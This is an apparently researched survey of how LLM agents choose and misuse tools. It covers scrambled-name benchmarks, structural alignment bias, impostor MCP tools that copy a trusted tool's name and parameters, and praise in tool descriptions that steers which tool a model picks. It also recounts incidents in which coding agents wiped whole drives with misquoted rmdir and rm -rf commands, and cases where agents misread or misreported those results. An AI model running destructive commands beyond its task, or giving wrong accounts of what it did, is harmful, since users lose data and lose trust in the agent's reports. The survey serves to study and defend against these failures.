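Toh and colleagues count every action beyond the necessary five in the later tasks as overhead. By that count, the overhead was 5.6 times the number of actions needed for tracing for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7.5 times for Claude Sonnet 5. This overstates the effect of changing the names a little, because the two models also used about 10 and 16 actions per later task when the names stayed fixed. Subtracting those figures leaves 19 and 21 extra actions, which is still between four and five times the number needed for tracing.

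Neither model had complete notes. By the end of the first task, Gemini had got a proper response from about 21 of the 28 tools and Sonnet from about 22, so some chains would have led to a tool they had never identified. But they rarely tried even the next name in the chain. After a call revealed a moved tool, Gemini tried the next name within three actions 11.0% of the time and Sonnet 14.1%, compared with 10.8% and 10.6% for picking at random.

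Real software updates seldom rotate names among tools, so an agent that can't handle this could still be useful. It is more worrying that the agents had information that would have narrowed the search and didn't use it. Some didn't notice that anything had changed. Qwen 3.6 27B had been using `fn_fc40` to search for files, and after a shift its calls began returning empty results. The agent guessed that the file name might have a numeric suffix, or something similar, and kept calling `fn_fc40` with small variations. Comparing the output codes with those from its earlier searches would have shown that the name now belonged to a different tool.

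#### More reasoning and better notes

More reasoning helped the agents finish. With shifting names, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of episodes at its low reasoning setting and 90% at its high one, while Sonnet 5 went from 60% to 100%. At the low setting, Gemini quit in every episode it failed, while Sonnet kept going until it ran out of actions. Sonnet followed the chain about as often at both settings (14.0% of the time at low and 14.1% at high), but at the high setting it wasted fewer calls on tools it had already tried, 132 per episode instead of 164.

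Toh and colleagues' measurements contradict their description of this as more exhaustive search that uses far more tokens. Gemini used between 3,300 and 3,400 tokens per solved task at every setting. Sonnet used 13,274 at the low setting and 11,652 at the high one, because it spent many tokens on tasks it never solved.

They also gave four of the models a persistent memory: a table of what each tool name seemed to do and a list of steps that had solved earlier tasks. The harness included both in the prompt at every step, and the agent could revise them. On average, memory raised the completion rate by 14 percentage points when tool names shifted and by 9 when all the difficulties were combined. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved most in the combined test, completing 10 of 20 episodes instead of 4.

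Even when it had the table, Gemini followed the chain only 12.8% of the time, close to the 10.9% expected by chance. Notes can also preserve a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly more calls to outdated names with memory than without it (2.8 per task versus 2.4).

### Descriptions without parameters

The function-calling part of OpaqueToolsBench removes less information. Hallinan and colleagues took 150 simple tasks, such as getting the current weather or calculating the area of a polygon, from an existing benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. They renamed each task's two to four tools `function_1`, `function_2` and so on. In one setting the agent sees only these names. In another it also sees the real descriptions, and in a third it sees the parameter names but no descriptions. The study used GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini as agents to test ToolObserver, a method for improving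 tool descriptions from experience.

With full documentation, the agents scored 95%. With the real descriptions but no parameters, they scored zero because they kept calling the tools without any arguments. They probably assumed the tools needed none, as would be true if an ordinary tool definition listed no parameters. This is also a prior expectation, but about how people write definitions rather than what a particular tool does. The zero is therefore a poor measure of how useful descriptions are, because an agent could understand what a tool was for and still fail every task.

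Parameter names were much more useful. In that setting, GPT-5 scored 75% and GPT-5-mini 76% after a method called EasyTool rewrote the definitions without running the tools. In the other two settings, EasyTool left the score at zero. An agent can use parameter names to work out what to supply and also what a tool is for. For example, a tool that takes `latitude` and `longitude` is unlikely to calculate the area of a polygon.

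In the chess part of the benchmark, neither the names nor the parameters distinguish one tool from another. GPT-5 played by choosing among four tools that suggest moves, each of which was strong in one phase of the game and chose random legal moves in the others. Without documentation, GPT-5 picked the right tool for 23.5% of its moves, slightly less than the 25% expected from random choice. With full documentation, it picked the right one for 64.4%. An agent can't learn much about a tool from a single suggested move, so it learns much less from calling a tool once here than it does on the simulated server.

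### A working tool that stops working

The agents in ScrambleToolBench had no reason to trust a tool until they had tried it. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) examined how agents behave when a tool they have come to rely on stops working. The tools have ordinary names, but several appear to do the same job, and the names don't indicate which ones work. The test resembles the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in psychology, in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

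In the main version, a user repeatedly asks an agent to find a meeting time and draft a message proposing it. The agent has 15 tools for finding a time, with names such as `calendar_lookup` and `slot_window_lookup`, and all of them accept the same parameters. The tools belong to three groups, A, B and C, and only one group works at any moment. Tools in the other two groups return a bare failure message.

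Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. The session then splits into three copies. B keeps working in the first, A works again in the second, and C works for the first time in the third. The table gives the percentage of the next 25 requests that each model completed, averaged over 16 runs. A request counts as complete if the agent used at least one working tool and the necessary supporting tools, and took no forbidden action, such as sending the message.

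| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

All four models did worst when they had to move to a group that had never worked before. In a smaller trial of six runs, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99% of requests after that change, so not every model has this difficulty.

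A model can score high when A works again without having adapted. MiMo often called tools from both A and B in the same turn, so some of its calls would succeed whichever of the two worked. In one transcript, when the working tools switched to C, MiMo roughly doubled its calls to the A and B tools. Those calls all failed, and it never tried a tool from C.

DeepSeek tended to settle on one group early and keep using it. In one run it used only group A throughout, even after the change to B and then to C. When its lookups returned errors after the second change, it reasoned only briefly, writing "All failed", then took a time from a supporting tool that compares time zones and drafted the message. It handled all 25 requests after that change this way, and none of the drafts was based on a successful lookup. The skill descriptions in its harness listed the other groups, so it could have found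 one that worked in a few calls.

These habits came from the session, not from training. When Ye changed which tools served as A, B and C for GPT-5.5, the model still made the smallest share of its calls to whichever group was newly working. If a preference for certain names had caused this, the smallest share should have stayed with the same names.

Clearer error messages did not help much. Ye replaced the bare failure with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable, and in a handful of runs neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek adapted noticeably better. In the OpenAgent study, the agent trained by reinforcement learning switched tools after an error, but the error message included the replacement's name.

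An explicit instruction worked for some models. Ye told the agents to keep using whichever tool had last succeeded and to switch to another group as soon as it failed. The test's main score is the probability that, if one call is picked at random from the period after each change, all the picked calls went to working groups. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo's barely moved, from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini Flash-Lite's went from 0.25 to 0.32. GPT-5.5 had usually called the working group even without the instruction, but it scored low because it called the others as well. Much of its gain came from dropping those extra calls. DeepSeek had missed the working group altogether in about a third of the turns after a change to C, and with the instruction it no longer did.

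### A missing name and a misleading one

A random name suggests no particular behaviour, so it cannot suggest the wrong one. ScrambleToolBench and OpaqueToolsBench therefore measure how much agents depend on names and definitions, while the shifting names and Ye's test measure how slowly agents revise a belief they formed during the session. None of them measures the harm done by a misleading name, which can be greater than the harm of having no name, as it was for the adult-price tool in the OpenAgent study.

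A misleading name also gives an agent less reason to investigate. *When Tool Documentation Falls Short*, a post by Samaya AI, where several of the OpaqueToolsBench researchers work, gives the example of a market-data tool that appears to return live prices but returns prices that are an hour old. An agent that uses it to explain a sudden move in a share price gets no error and has no obvious reason to check the timestamps. If the tool were named `fn_7c1e`, the agent would have to study the output to learn what the tool did, and might notice the timestamps.

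The best performers in ScrambleToolBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5, also relied on trial and error, trying about three quarters of the unknown commands during the first task. This was safe because all 28 tools on the simulated server only return information, so a wrong guess uses one action and changes nothing. On a real server, where one of those commands might delete files, an agent that explored this way could do serious damage before it learned what the command was for.

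## Tools that resemble the right one

A user asks whether *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* is on sale on the Canadian PlayStation Store. The agent's only tool, `check_nintendo_switch_game_on_sale`, takes a game title and a region. The tool's name and description are accurate, and both show that it can't answer the question. The agent calls it anyway, entering the game's title and Canada.

*Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce structural alignment bias, a tendency to call a tool whenever the details of a request fit its parameters, even if the tool cannot do what the user wants.

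### When every detail fits

Let $A_q$ be the set of details in a request $q$, and $P_t$ the set of parameters of a tool $t$. The request and the tool are structurally aligned if the details and parameters can be paired off with none left over:

$$b_{t,q} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_q \cong P_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The PlayStation request has two details, a game and a country, and the Switch tool has a parameter for each, so $b_{t,q} = 1$. This value doesn't measure whether the tool serves the user's goal. Many earlier tests couldn't separate matching parameters from matching purpose because they paired each request with a random tool, which usually had the wrong purpose and the wrong parameters.

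To separate them, the team built the SABEval dataset. They turned existing tools into 101 templates, such as `check_<game_platform>_game_on_sale`, and filled in each template to make sibling tools for the Switch, PlayStation, Xbox and other platforms. GPT-4o wrote requests for each sibling, with a value for every parameter. The team then paired requests written for one tool with a sibling of that tool, which gave 5,050 cases. The only tool available in each case is the wrong one, so any call counts as an error.

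The tests covered five small open models: three sizes of Qwen3, and two models that other developers had trained specifically to call tools, ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B. The score was the share of cases in which the model's most probable first token was the one that opens a tool call. This is quick to compute, but it doesn't measure what the model does with the tool's result. Looking up the Switch price does little harm if the model says which price it found, but misleads the user if the model reports it as the PlayStation price.

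With randomly paired tools, no model made a call in more than 0.16% of cases. On SABEval, Watt-Tool made a call in 10.5% of cases and the other four models in 34% to 42%. The rate rose as the team added parameters to the tools and matching details to the requests, reaching 90.4% for Qwen3-14B with four additions.

The team also broke the alignment by taking the version with one added parameter and replacing a parameter with one that the request had no value for. They kept the tool's name the same. Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 53% to 23%, and Watt-Tool's from 18% to 3%. The tool was no less suitable than before, so the fit of the parameters must have caused many of the calls.

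To test whether the models were only responding to shared vocabulary, the team moved details from the parameters into the description. For example, a tool for recommending sandals to a given gender became a tool for recommending men's sandals. This made the tool's text more similar to the request, but the models called it less often.

Neither using a larger model nor letting it reason eliminated the errors. Qwen3-32B made the wrong call in 62% of the cases with one added parameter, slightly more often than the smaller versions. Letting Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B reason before answering reduced their error rates on a sample of these cases from about half to about 30%.

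### Two competing pathways

Liu and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention weights, which control how much information flows from one part of the text to another. They propose that one set of weights checks whether the tool's purpose suits the request and makes refusal more likely, while another matches details in the request to the tool's parameters and makes a call more likely. They measured this in four steps.

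1. They scored how strongly a model leaned towards calling the tool. If $w_{\text{tool}}$ is the token that opens a call and $R$ is a set of words that typically open a refusal, the score for an input $x$ is

$$m(x) = \log P(w_{\text{tool}} \mid x) - \max_{w \in R} \log P(w \mid x).$$

2. They estimated how much $m$ would change if they set a given attention weight to zero. For the refusal pathway, they used the same score with its sign reversed.
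3. They repeated the estimate on altered cases in which the model's decision flipped. For the matching pathway, they took wrong calls and replaced a parameter so that the model refused. For the meaning pathway, they took correct refusals and supplied the right tool so that the model called it.
4. They kept the weights that mattered much more in the original cases than in the altered ones. In Qwen3-8B, they kept 23.

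When Qwen3-8B called the wrong tool, the meaning pathway was weaker and the matching pathway stronger than when it refused. On 500 new cases, the model normally called the wrong tool 53% of the time. Switching off the meaning pathway raised that rate to 100%, and doubling the pathway lowered the rate to zero. Switching off the matching pathway lowered the rate to 10%, and doubling that pathway raised the rate to 95%.

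The scaling test shows that these weights affect the decision. It is weaker evidence about what they compute, because the team selected them for their effect on calling and refusing. The claim that one pathway checks meaning and the other matches structure depends mostly on the comparisons in step 3.

The proposed remedy strengthens the first pathway and weakens the second while the model runs, without retraining it. It cut wrong calls from 56% to 11%, averaged over the five models and all versions of the dataset. A model that refused more often would also do well on this test, so the team checked ordinary tool use on another benchmark, ACEBench, where no score changed by more than 4 points. The table compares the remedy with simpler ones for Qwen3-8B, on tools that were not used to find the pathways.

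| Change to Qwen3-8B | Wrong calls (%) | Wrong calls with four added parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 82.4 |
| Instruction to point out when no tool fits | 19.9 | 66.2 |
| One full example of a correct refusal | 63.7 | 97.0 |
| Rebalanced pathways | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Fine-tuning on SABEval | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Fine-tuning worked best, although the comparison used only SABEval, which contains the kind of case the model was fine-tuned on. Adding a worked example more than doubled the error rate, even though the example showed the model refusing. Liu and colleagues suspect that the example, by adding another complete tool definition, drew more of the model's attention to structure.

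*T-Lens* (2026) also uses a model's internal state, but to block a call instead of changing the decision. In its example, the small model Gemma-3-4B uses a body-mass-index tool to compute the area of a triangle, perhaps because both calculations take two measurements, one of which is a height. The method checks the model's state for signs of words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable", and blocks the call if they are strong enough. It prevented 55% of inappropriate calls on one test and 17% on another, compared with 23% and 13% for the best alternatives that needed no extra model calls.

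No one seems to have published SABEval results for the leading commercial models. The nearest evidence is in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer models on the irrelevant-tool questions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. A group that included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, compared with 62.5% for open models. The first group still called useless tools fairly often, but the test doesn't show how many of those calls happened because the parameters fitted.

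### A stranger's tool with a trusted name

In SABEval, a careful reader could always have spotted the wrong tool from its description. This is harder when the wrong tool copies the right one's text. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, 2026) studies "tool-provider misbinding", in which a request meant for one provider's tool goes to another provider's.

They connected each agent to two MCP servers. The trusted server had a tool that fetches a dataset and stores it, and the other server, which played the attacker, had one tool of its own. The attacker could not touch the trusted server, the model or the network, and controlled only how its own tool appeared in the list. The team varied three things about that tool:

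- its name, which was either the same as the trusted tool's or unrelated;
- its description, which was unrelated, copied, or rewritten to add claims of official approval;
- its parameters, which either accepted the same arguments or did not.

This gives 12 combinations. Each of five models ran every combination 50 times, five times for each of ten wordings of the request. The data were fake, and nothing left the test environment. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool and, in brackets, the percentage in which it asked the user for clarification. In the remaining trials, it chose the trusted tool.

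| What the attacker's tool copied | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.7 Max | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0 (2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 (20) |
| Description and parameters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| Name and description | 0 (22) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (46) |
| Name and parameters | 0 (22) | 40 | 12 | 28 | 60 (22) |
| All three | 6 (94) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 (16) |

A copied name had almost no effect by itself. Matching the parameters affected the choice most. When two of the three features already matched, matching the third raised the average to 78%, from 0% when the third was the parameters, 4% when it was the name, and 28% when it was the description.

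The last row reflects less badly on the models than it appears to. When all three match, the two entries have the same text, and a model that sees nothing else can only guess. Random guessing would pick the attacker's tool half the time, so a rate of 100% needs another explanation, and the order of the list is a likely one. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, found that two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, picked the first of two identical tools about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Anbiaee and colleagues do not mention varying the order. Claude usually asked the user, which was sensible, though they treat this as a sign that the problem remains unsolved.

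The row for name and parameters is better evidence of a mistaken expectation. In those trials, the attacker's tool was described as doing something unrelated, and the trusted tool was in the same list. Gemini still chose the attacker's tool in 60% of trials and Qwen in 40%. As in SABEval, matching arguments seem to have outweighed a mismatched description.

An attacker does not always need to use the trusted tool's name. When the attacker's tool had an unrelated name, matching parameters and a description that added claims of approval, DeepSeek chose it in 50% of trials, Gemini in 42% and Qwen in 20%. Claude never chose it but asked for clarification in 22% of trials. The models could not verify the claims.

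### How descriptions steer the choice

Earlier work had shown that a tool's description alone can strongly affect whether a model chooses it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one, mostly by adding praise and other claims about the tool. They ran each pair in both orders to cancel out the effect of position. With several edits combined, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 75.6% of cases and the original in 6.2%, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B the ratio was about 11 to 1.

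Both tools did the job, so these choices did the user no harm. Wang's study shows that praise can also lead models to choose a tool that can't do the job. When one tool had a numeric limit too low for the task, such as a cap on recipients for an email to 120 people, praising that tool raised GPT-5.4-nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51% and GPT-5.4-mini's from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, even when it was praised. Choosing such a tool would be close to the PlayStation mistake, and Wang's models may have avoided it because they always had a suitable tool to choose instead.

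Wang's work also partly retests the 2025 finding with newer models. Praise raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points in both GPT-5.4 models. In a looser exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the tool with the sales text in 68% of trials, and DeepSeek-V3 in 95%. On tasks with numeric limits, listing the limits as separate fields, with no sales text, raised GPT-5.4-nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%.

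Models have preferences among tools even when nobody has tried to influence them. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, define tool-selection bias as a systematic preference for some tools over others for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. They collected ten groups of five interchangeable web services and gave seven models 100 requests per group, rotating the order of the list. If a model chooses service $i$ with frequency $P_i$ from a group of $K$, its bias is

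$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|.$$

This measure is the share of choices that would have to change to make the distribution even. With five services, it is 0 for an even spread and 0.8 for a model that always picks the same one. The seven models averaged between 0.25 and 0.37.

The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the request in meaning. But together, the seven features the team measured explained less than 40% of the variation. Scrambling descriptions changed choices more than scrambling names did. This is consistent with the effect of names in the misbinding study, where copied names added a false clue rather than just removing a real one.

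Training exposure accounted for some of the rest. The team trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with references to one language-detection service. The model's use of that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% that an even split would give. To reduce the bias, they had a smaller model list every tool that could do the job, then picked one at random. Almost every tool it listed was suitable, though it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice is fair to providers, but it would be a poor defence against an impostor, which would also get its share of the calls.

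### Identifying a tool by its provider

A tool's name can suggest what the tool is for, but an agent can't tell from the name who runs it. Tools often share names even when no attacker is involved. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* surveyed 1,470 MCP servers and found 775 tools with the same name as another tool, including tools named `search` on 32 servers.

Applications differ in how they handle tools with the same name. According to Microsoft, Claude Code adds a prefix to each tool's name, while OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, stops with an error. The Java framework Spring also lets programmers generate prefixes, according to its documentation page *Interface McpToolNamePrefixGenerator*. A prefix distinguishes the two tools, but it doesn't verify who provides them if it comes from a name the server chose for itself.

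A stricter harness could treat the server and the tool name together as the tool's identity. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, describes one that checks each call before running it:

1. If the call names a server, the harness confirms that this server offers the tool.
2. If the call gives only a tool name, the harness looks for every connected server that offers it. When there are several, it refuses to guess and requires the model to name one.
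3. It compares the tool's current definition with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the definition when the server first listed it. If the definition has changed, it rejects the call.
4. It checks the arguments against the tool's parameters.

Iyer tested ten models on a tool list merged from several servers and counted 154 calls that these rules would reject. In 114 of them, the name matched tools on more than one server, and in the other 40, no server offered the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 produced such calls in 57% of its trials, so the check is still necessary with a capable model.

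The strict rule also blocks every harmless call that uses a shared tool name without specifying a server. Iyer's milder version picks a server automatically when all the candidates are equally trusted, and refuses only when their trust levels differ. However, two equally trusted servers can still have tools that share a name but behave differently.

All of this depends on the harness identifying each server correctly. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for a network of agents, keeps a server's description of itself separate from what the network has verified, and stores each tool with its server, version and digest. Anbiaee and colleagues suggest that providers sign their tool lists so that a harness can verify where a tool came from.

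Calling the Switch tool for the PlayStation request would pass all four of Iyer's checks, because the tool exists, its server is genuine and both arguments are valid. Knowing the provider would not have helped.

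## Shell commands that deleted the wrong files

In 2025 and 2026, many users reported that a coding agent had tried to delete one folder and wiped a home directory or most of a drive instead. In the best-documented cases, the agent chose a reasonable command but misjudged how the shell would interpret it.

A shell is a program that takes a line of text, interprets its quotes and special characters, and starts the programs that the line names. Linux machines mostly use Bash, while Windows has PowerShell and an older shell, `cmd`. Some characters have different meanings in these three shells.

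### From PowerShell to `rmdir`

On 28 July 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor had finished converting a spreadsheet and wanted to remove its temporary folder. Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, a report on Cursor's user forum, gives the command it ran:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""
```

Here `cmd /c` starts the older shell and gives it a command to run. `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` turns off the request for confirmation. The agent wanted quotes around the whole inner command and also around the path, so it put a backslash before each inner quote. In Bash, that keeps the outer string open. PowerShell uses a backtick for this and treats a backslash as an ordinary character. Under the rules of Windows PowerShell, the version built into Windows, the line works out as follows:

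1. PowerShell opens a string at the first quote. The backslash before the second quote has no special meaning, so the second quote closes the string. The string contains `rmdir /s /q \`.
2. PowerShell takes the rest of the line as a separate argument. The two quotes at the end enclose nothing and disappear, which leaves `d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\`.
3. PowerShell passes both arguments to `cmd`, with new quotes around the first because it contains spaces. `cmd` strips those quotes and runs `rmdir /s /q \ d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\`.
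4. `rmdir` accepts more than one folder, and the first one here is `\`. On Windows, a lone backslash means the top of the current drive. The terminal was working on drive D, so `rmdir` starts deleting everything on D.

The error messages fit this reading because they list files under `\Program Files` and `\System Volume Information` without a drive letter, as they would if the target were `\`. Windows recorded 210,201 deletions in about 40 seconds. The temporary folder itself survived, probably because the terminal was inside it and Windows does not remove a folder in use.

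Both backslashes next to quotes are failed escapes, and the first becomes the target. Aleksey_Nm instead blames a final backslash that the path did not have, and the terminal's location inside the folder. That location matters mainly because it determines which drive `\` refers to.

The agent could have found the problem safely by replacing `rmdir` with `echo`. The line would then have printed a stray backslash followed by the path, without deleting anything.

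#### Other reports of the same failure

On 15 June 2026, a Cursor agent moved a user's project to another drive, then tried to delete the empty folder left on the desktop with a command that used the same arrangement of quotes. According to the user's report, *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, the command deleted about 200 GB, and the user had to reinstall Windows. A month earlier, a Cursor agent with administrator rights deleted about 250 GB from a live web server after the one-word prompt "sync", as the server's operator wrote in *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*.

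OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, produced the same kind of command. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a user describes how Codex emptied a workspace while trying to remove a small test folder in it named `qa,comma`. The user guessed that the path was lost and `rmdir` defaulted to the current folder. By the steps above, the target would have been the whole drive, and the deletion may have been cut short when the command timed out after about 14 seconds. Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, attributes a Reddit user's data loss in February to the same mistake, a backslash that should have been a backtick, which `cmd` read as the root of the drive.

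Google's coding tool Antigravity may have failed this way too. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a forum post about a loss in July 2026, the agent reports its command as `rmdir /s /q \`, which is exactly the string that PowerShell produces in step 1. An agent's explanation is weak evidence because it may be a guess, but this agent claimed to be reading its log. An earlier Antigravity loss, from late 2025, is harder to classify. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, attributes it to a path parsing error that turned the target into `d:\`.

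The mechanism is well established because the shells' rules are public, several users posted the exact command, and Cursor's staff confirmed that this quoting can redirect a deletion to the root of a drive. The size of each loss is known only from the affected user's account, although the June report draws on Cursor's stored records and the July report on Windows's log of file changes.

Much less is known about the largest group of losses. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum that began in March 2026, users describe losing 240, 370 and 700 GB. Most of those who mention their settings had turned on Full Access, which lets the agent work outside the project folder. Very few users could supply the command. One posted a `cmd /c "rd ..."` line (`rd` is short for `rmdir`) with no backslashes before the inner quotes. PowerShell would split the path in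 that line at its spaces, and none of the resulting pieces names the folder whose contents the user lost. Either a backslash disappeared when the user posted the line, or something else deleted the files.

#### Why the agents used `cmd`

Some agents switched to `cmd` after PowerShell's deletion command, `Remove-Item`, failed. In *Agent ran rmdir /s /q on Windows and deleted user profile data*, `Remove-Item` failed because a file was in use, and the agent then switched to `cmd` and deleted most of a user profile folder.

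*Possible catastrophic deletion triggered by Remove-Item path expansion in Cursor* describes an agent that tried to delete a folder whose path included the names `[variationId]` and `[episodeId]`. PowerShell treats square brackets in a path as a wildcard that matches any single character inside them, so `Remove-Item` would match only folders with one-letter names. The agent had also set it to hide errors. The agent could have turned the wildcards off with `-LiteralPath`, but it tried to escape the brackets, made two more attempts, and then ran `cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"f:\work\...`. The user lost drive F. The report's title names `Remove-Item` as the possible cause, but the final command matches the other cases and is the more likely cause.

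This agent had just written three commands in PowerShell, so it evidently knew which shell it was using, but it still escaped the quotes as if it were in Bash. This is the best evidence in these reports that the mistake came from a prior expectation rather than ignorance of the environment.

#### What the agents made of the output

The June agent ended its command with a check for whether the desktop folder still existed. The July agent's output also ended with a marker that its folder was still there. Such a check shows whether the intended folder is gone, but not whether anything else was deleted. The July agent concluded that its cleanup had failed, although the error messages listed folders from all over the drive. In the Codex thread, one user's agent noticed that Git had disappeared from the session and went looking for it. The user later found that Git was no longer on the machine.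 The June agent did recognise what had happened, noting in its reasoning that a quoting problem had deleted the root of drive C, and then that the move had succeeded.

### The same mistake between two Linux shells

On 19 July 2026, Claude Code was clearing an application's cache for the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. The society's project director reported the result in GitHub issue 82165, and The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* retells it. The agent used the `find` program to look for folders with "ache" in their names and to start a second shell, `sh`, for each one. This is the part that did the damage:

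```bash
sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {}
```

For each folder, `find` replaces the braces with the folder's path, which `sh` receives as `$1`. The agent meant `sh` to fill in `$1`, but Bash fills in variables inside double quotes before it starts `find`. In the outer shell `$1` was empty, so `sh` received `rm -rf ""/*`, a command to delete everything in the file system. Single quotes around the inner command would have left `$1` for `sh` to fill in.

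The backslashes work here because this is Bash. The mistake was about which of two shells would read the text first. The `echo` test would also have exposed this mistake by printing the names of the system's top-level folders.

This Linux system was running inside Windows through WSL2, which makes the Windows drives available as folders under `/mnt`, so the deletion spread to drives C and D. WSL2 probably gave the command the Windows user's own access to those drives. The CyberSec Guru attributes the spread to elevated privileges, but the agent had started `sh` with `sudo -u www-data`, which runs a command as the web server's account. That account normally has few rights, and `rm` does not gain more as it runs. The command's `2>/dev/null` also discarded error messages, so the agent had less information than the agents on Windows.

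The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only known photographs of some sites. The account comes from the director, a former IT professional. Readers can check his explanation of the command against Bash's rules, but they have to rely on his report for the rest.

### QuoteBench: the same program by two routes

Incidents like these show that nested shells cause trouble, but not how often. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in Bash by keeping a model's program fixed and changing only how it reached the shell.

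The benchmark has 56 tasks, such as writing exact text to a file, renaming files and saving a change in Git. They come in 14 families, each with one easy version and three that involve awkward characters. The model gets one attempt and replies with a single Bash command. A program then compares the resulting files with the required ones, so any command that produces the right result passes.

On the direct route, Bash receives the reply $R$ unchanged. On the nested route, the harness puts the reply between double quotes to make `bash -c "R"`, which an outer shell parses first. The first double quote in the reply then closes the outer string, much as in step 1 of the Windows example. The outer shell may also fill in variables too early, as in the Mythic Society's case.

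Li and colleagues also collected a second set of replies after adding a sentence to the prompt. The sentence described the nested route but included no advice about quoting. They ran both sets by both routes. The table shows the percentage of tasks passed for six of the eight models. In the headings, the first letter is the route the model was told about and the second is the route the team used, with R for direct and N for nested.

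| Model | RR | RN | NN | NR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 30.4 | 91.1 | 55.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 30.4 | 89.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2 | 25.0 | 80.4 | 33.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1 | 26.8 | 57.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.6 | 19.6 | 14.3 | 80.4 |

The first two columns use identical replies, so the difference between them is entirely due to the extra shell. That difference ranged from 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across the eight models. Of the 415 replies that worked when run directly, 292 failed when run through the extra shell. Success on the easy tasks still fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models use double quotes in even the most ordinary commands. The team repeated the test with a real remote login over SSH, and the losses were the same for seven models and differed by one task for the eighth.

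A test that compared only the first and third columns would miss most of this. The gap between them is the sum of two effects:

$$Y_{NN} - Y_{RR} = (Y_{RN} - Y_{RR}) + (Y_{NN} - Y_{RN}).$$

The extra shell lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 64.3 points, but advance notice of it restored 60.7, for a net loss of 3.6. Advance notice restored between 30.4 and 60.7 points for six of the eight models, and none for the two at the bottom of the table.

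The recovery depends on the description being accurate. When the team ran the adapted replies by the direct route, the same six models scored 28.6 to 64.3 points lower than with their ordinary replies. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote replies for a wrapper that used single quotes. Those replies passed 53 of 56 tasks with that wrapper, but only 10 with one that used double quotes. So the strong models were closely following the stated rule rather than writing commands that work in any shell.

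QuoteBench bears only indirectly on the Windows deletions because it leaves out PowerShell and `cmd`. The Windows agents wrote `cmd /c` themselves, so they knew about the second shell, but they seem to have had the wrong rule for the first, PowerShell. QuoteBench suggests that a capable model adapts well when told the command's route through the shells, but it doesn't show whether the same model follows PowerShell's rules without a reminder.

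Success codes were also a poor check in the benchmark, since between 23% and 47% of the failed commands returned one. ShellCheck, a program that looks for errors in shell scripts, missed about two-thirds of the replies that failed only by the nested route, because each was a valid command when read alone.

If the harness adds the extra shell, the fix is simple. When Li and colleagues escaped each reply correctly before pasting it in, all 448 had the same outcome as when run directly. Saving each reply as a temporary script and running that worked equally well. Neither fix helps if the model itself writes the faulty wrapper, as it did on Windows.

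### Links that lead out of a folder

Even a correctly quoted command can delete files that the agent didn't know were there. A Windows junction, for example, looks like a folder but redirects to another one. When deleting recursively, some programs remove only the junction, while others also delete the files in the folder it points to.

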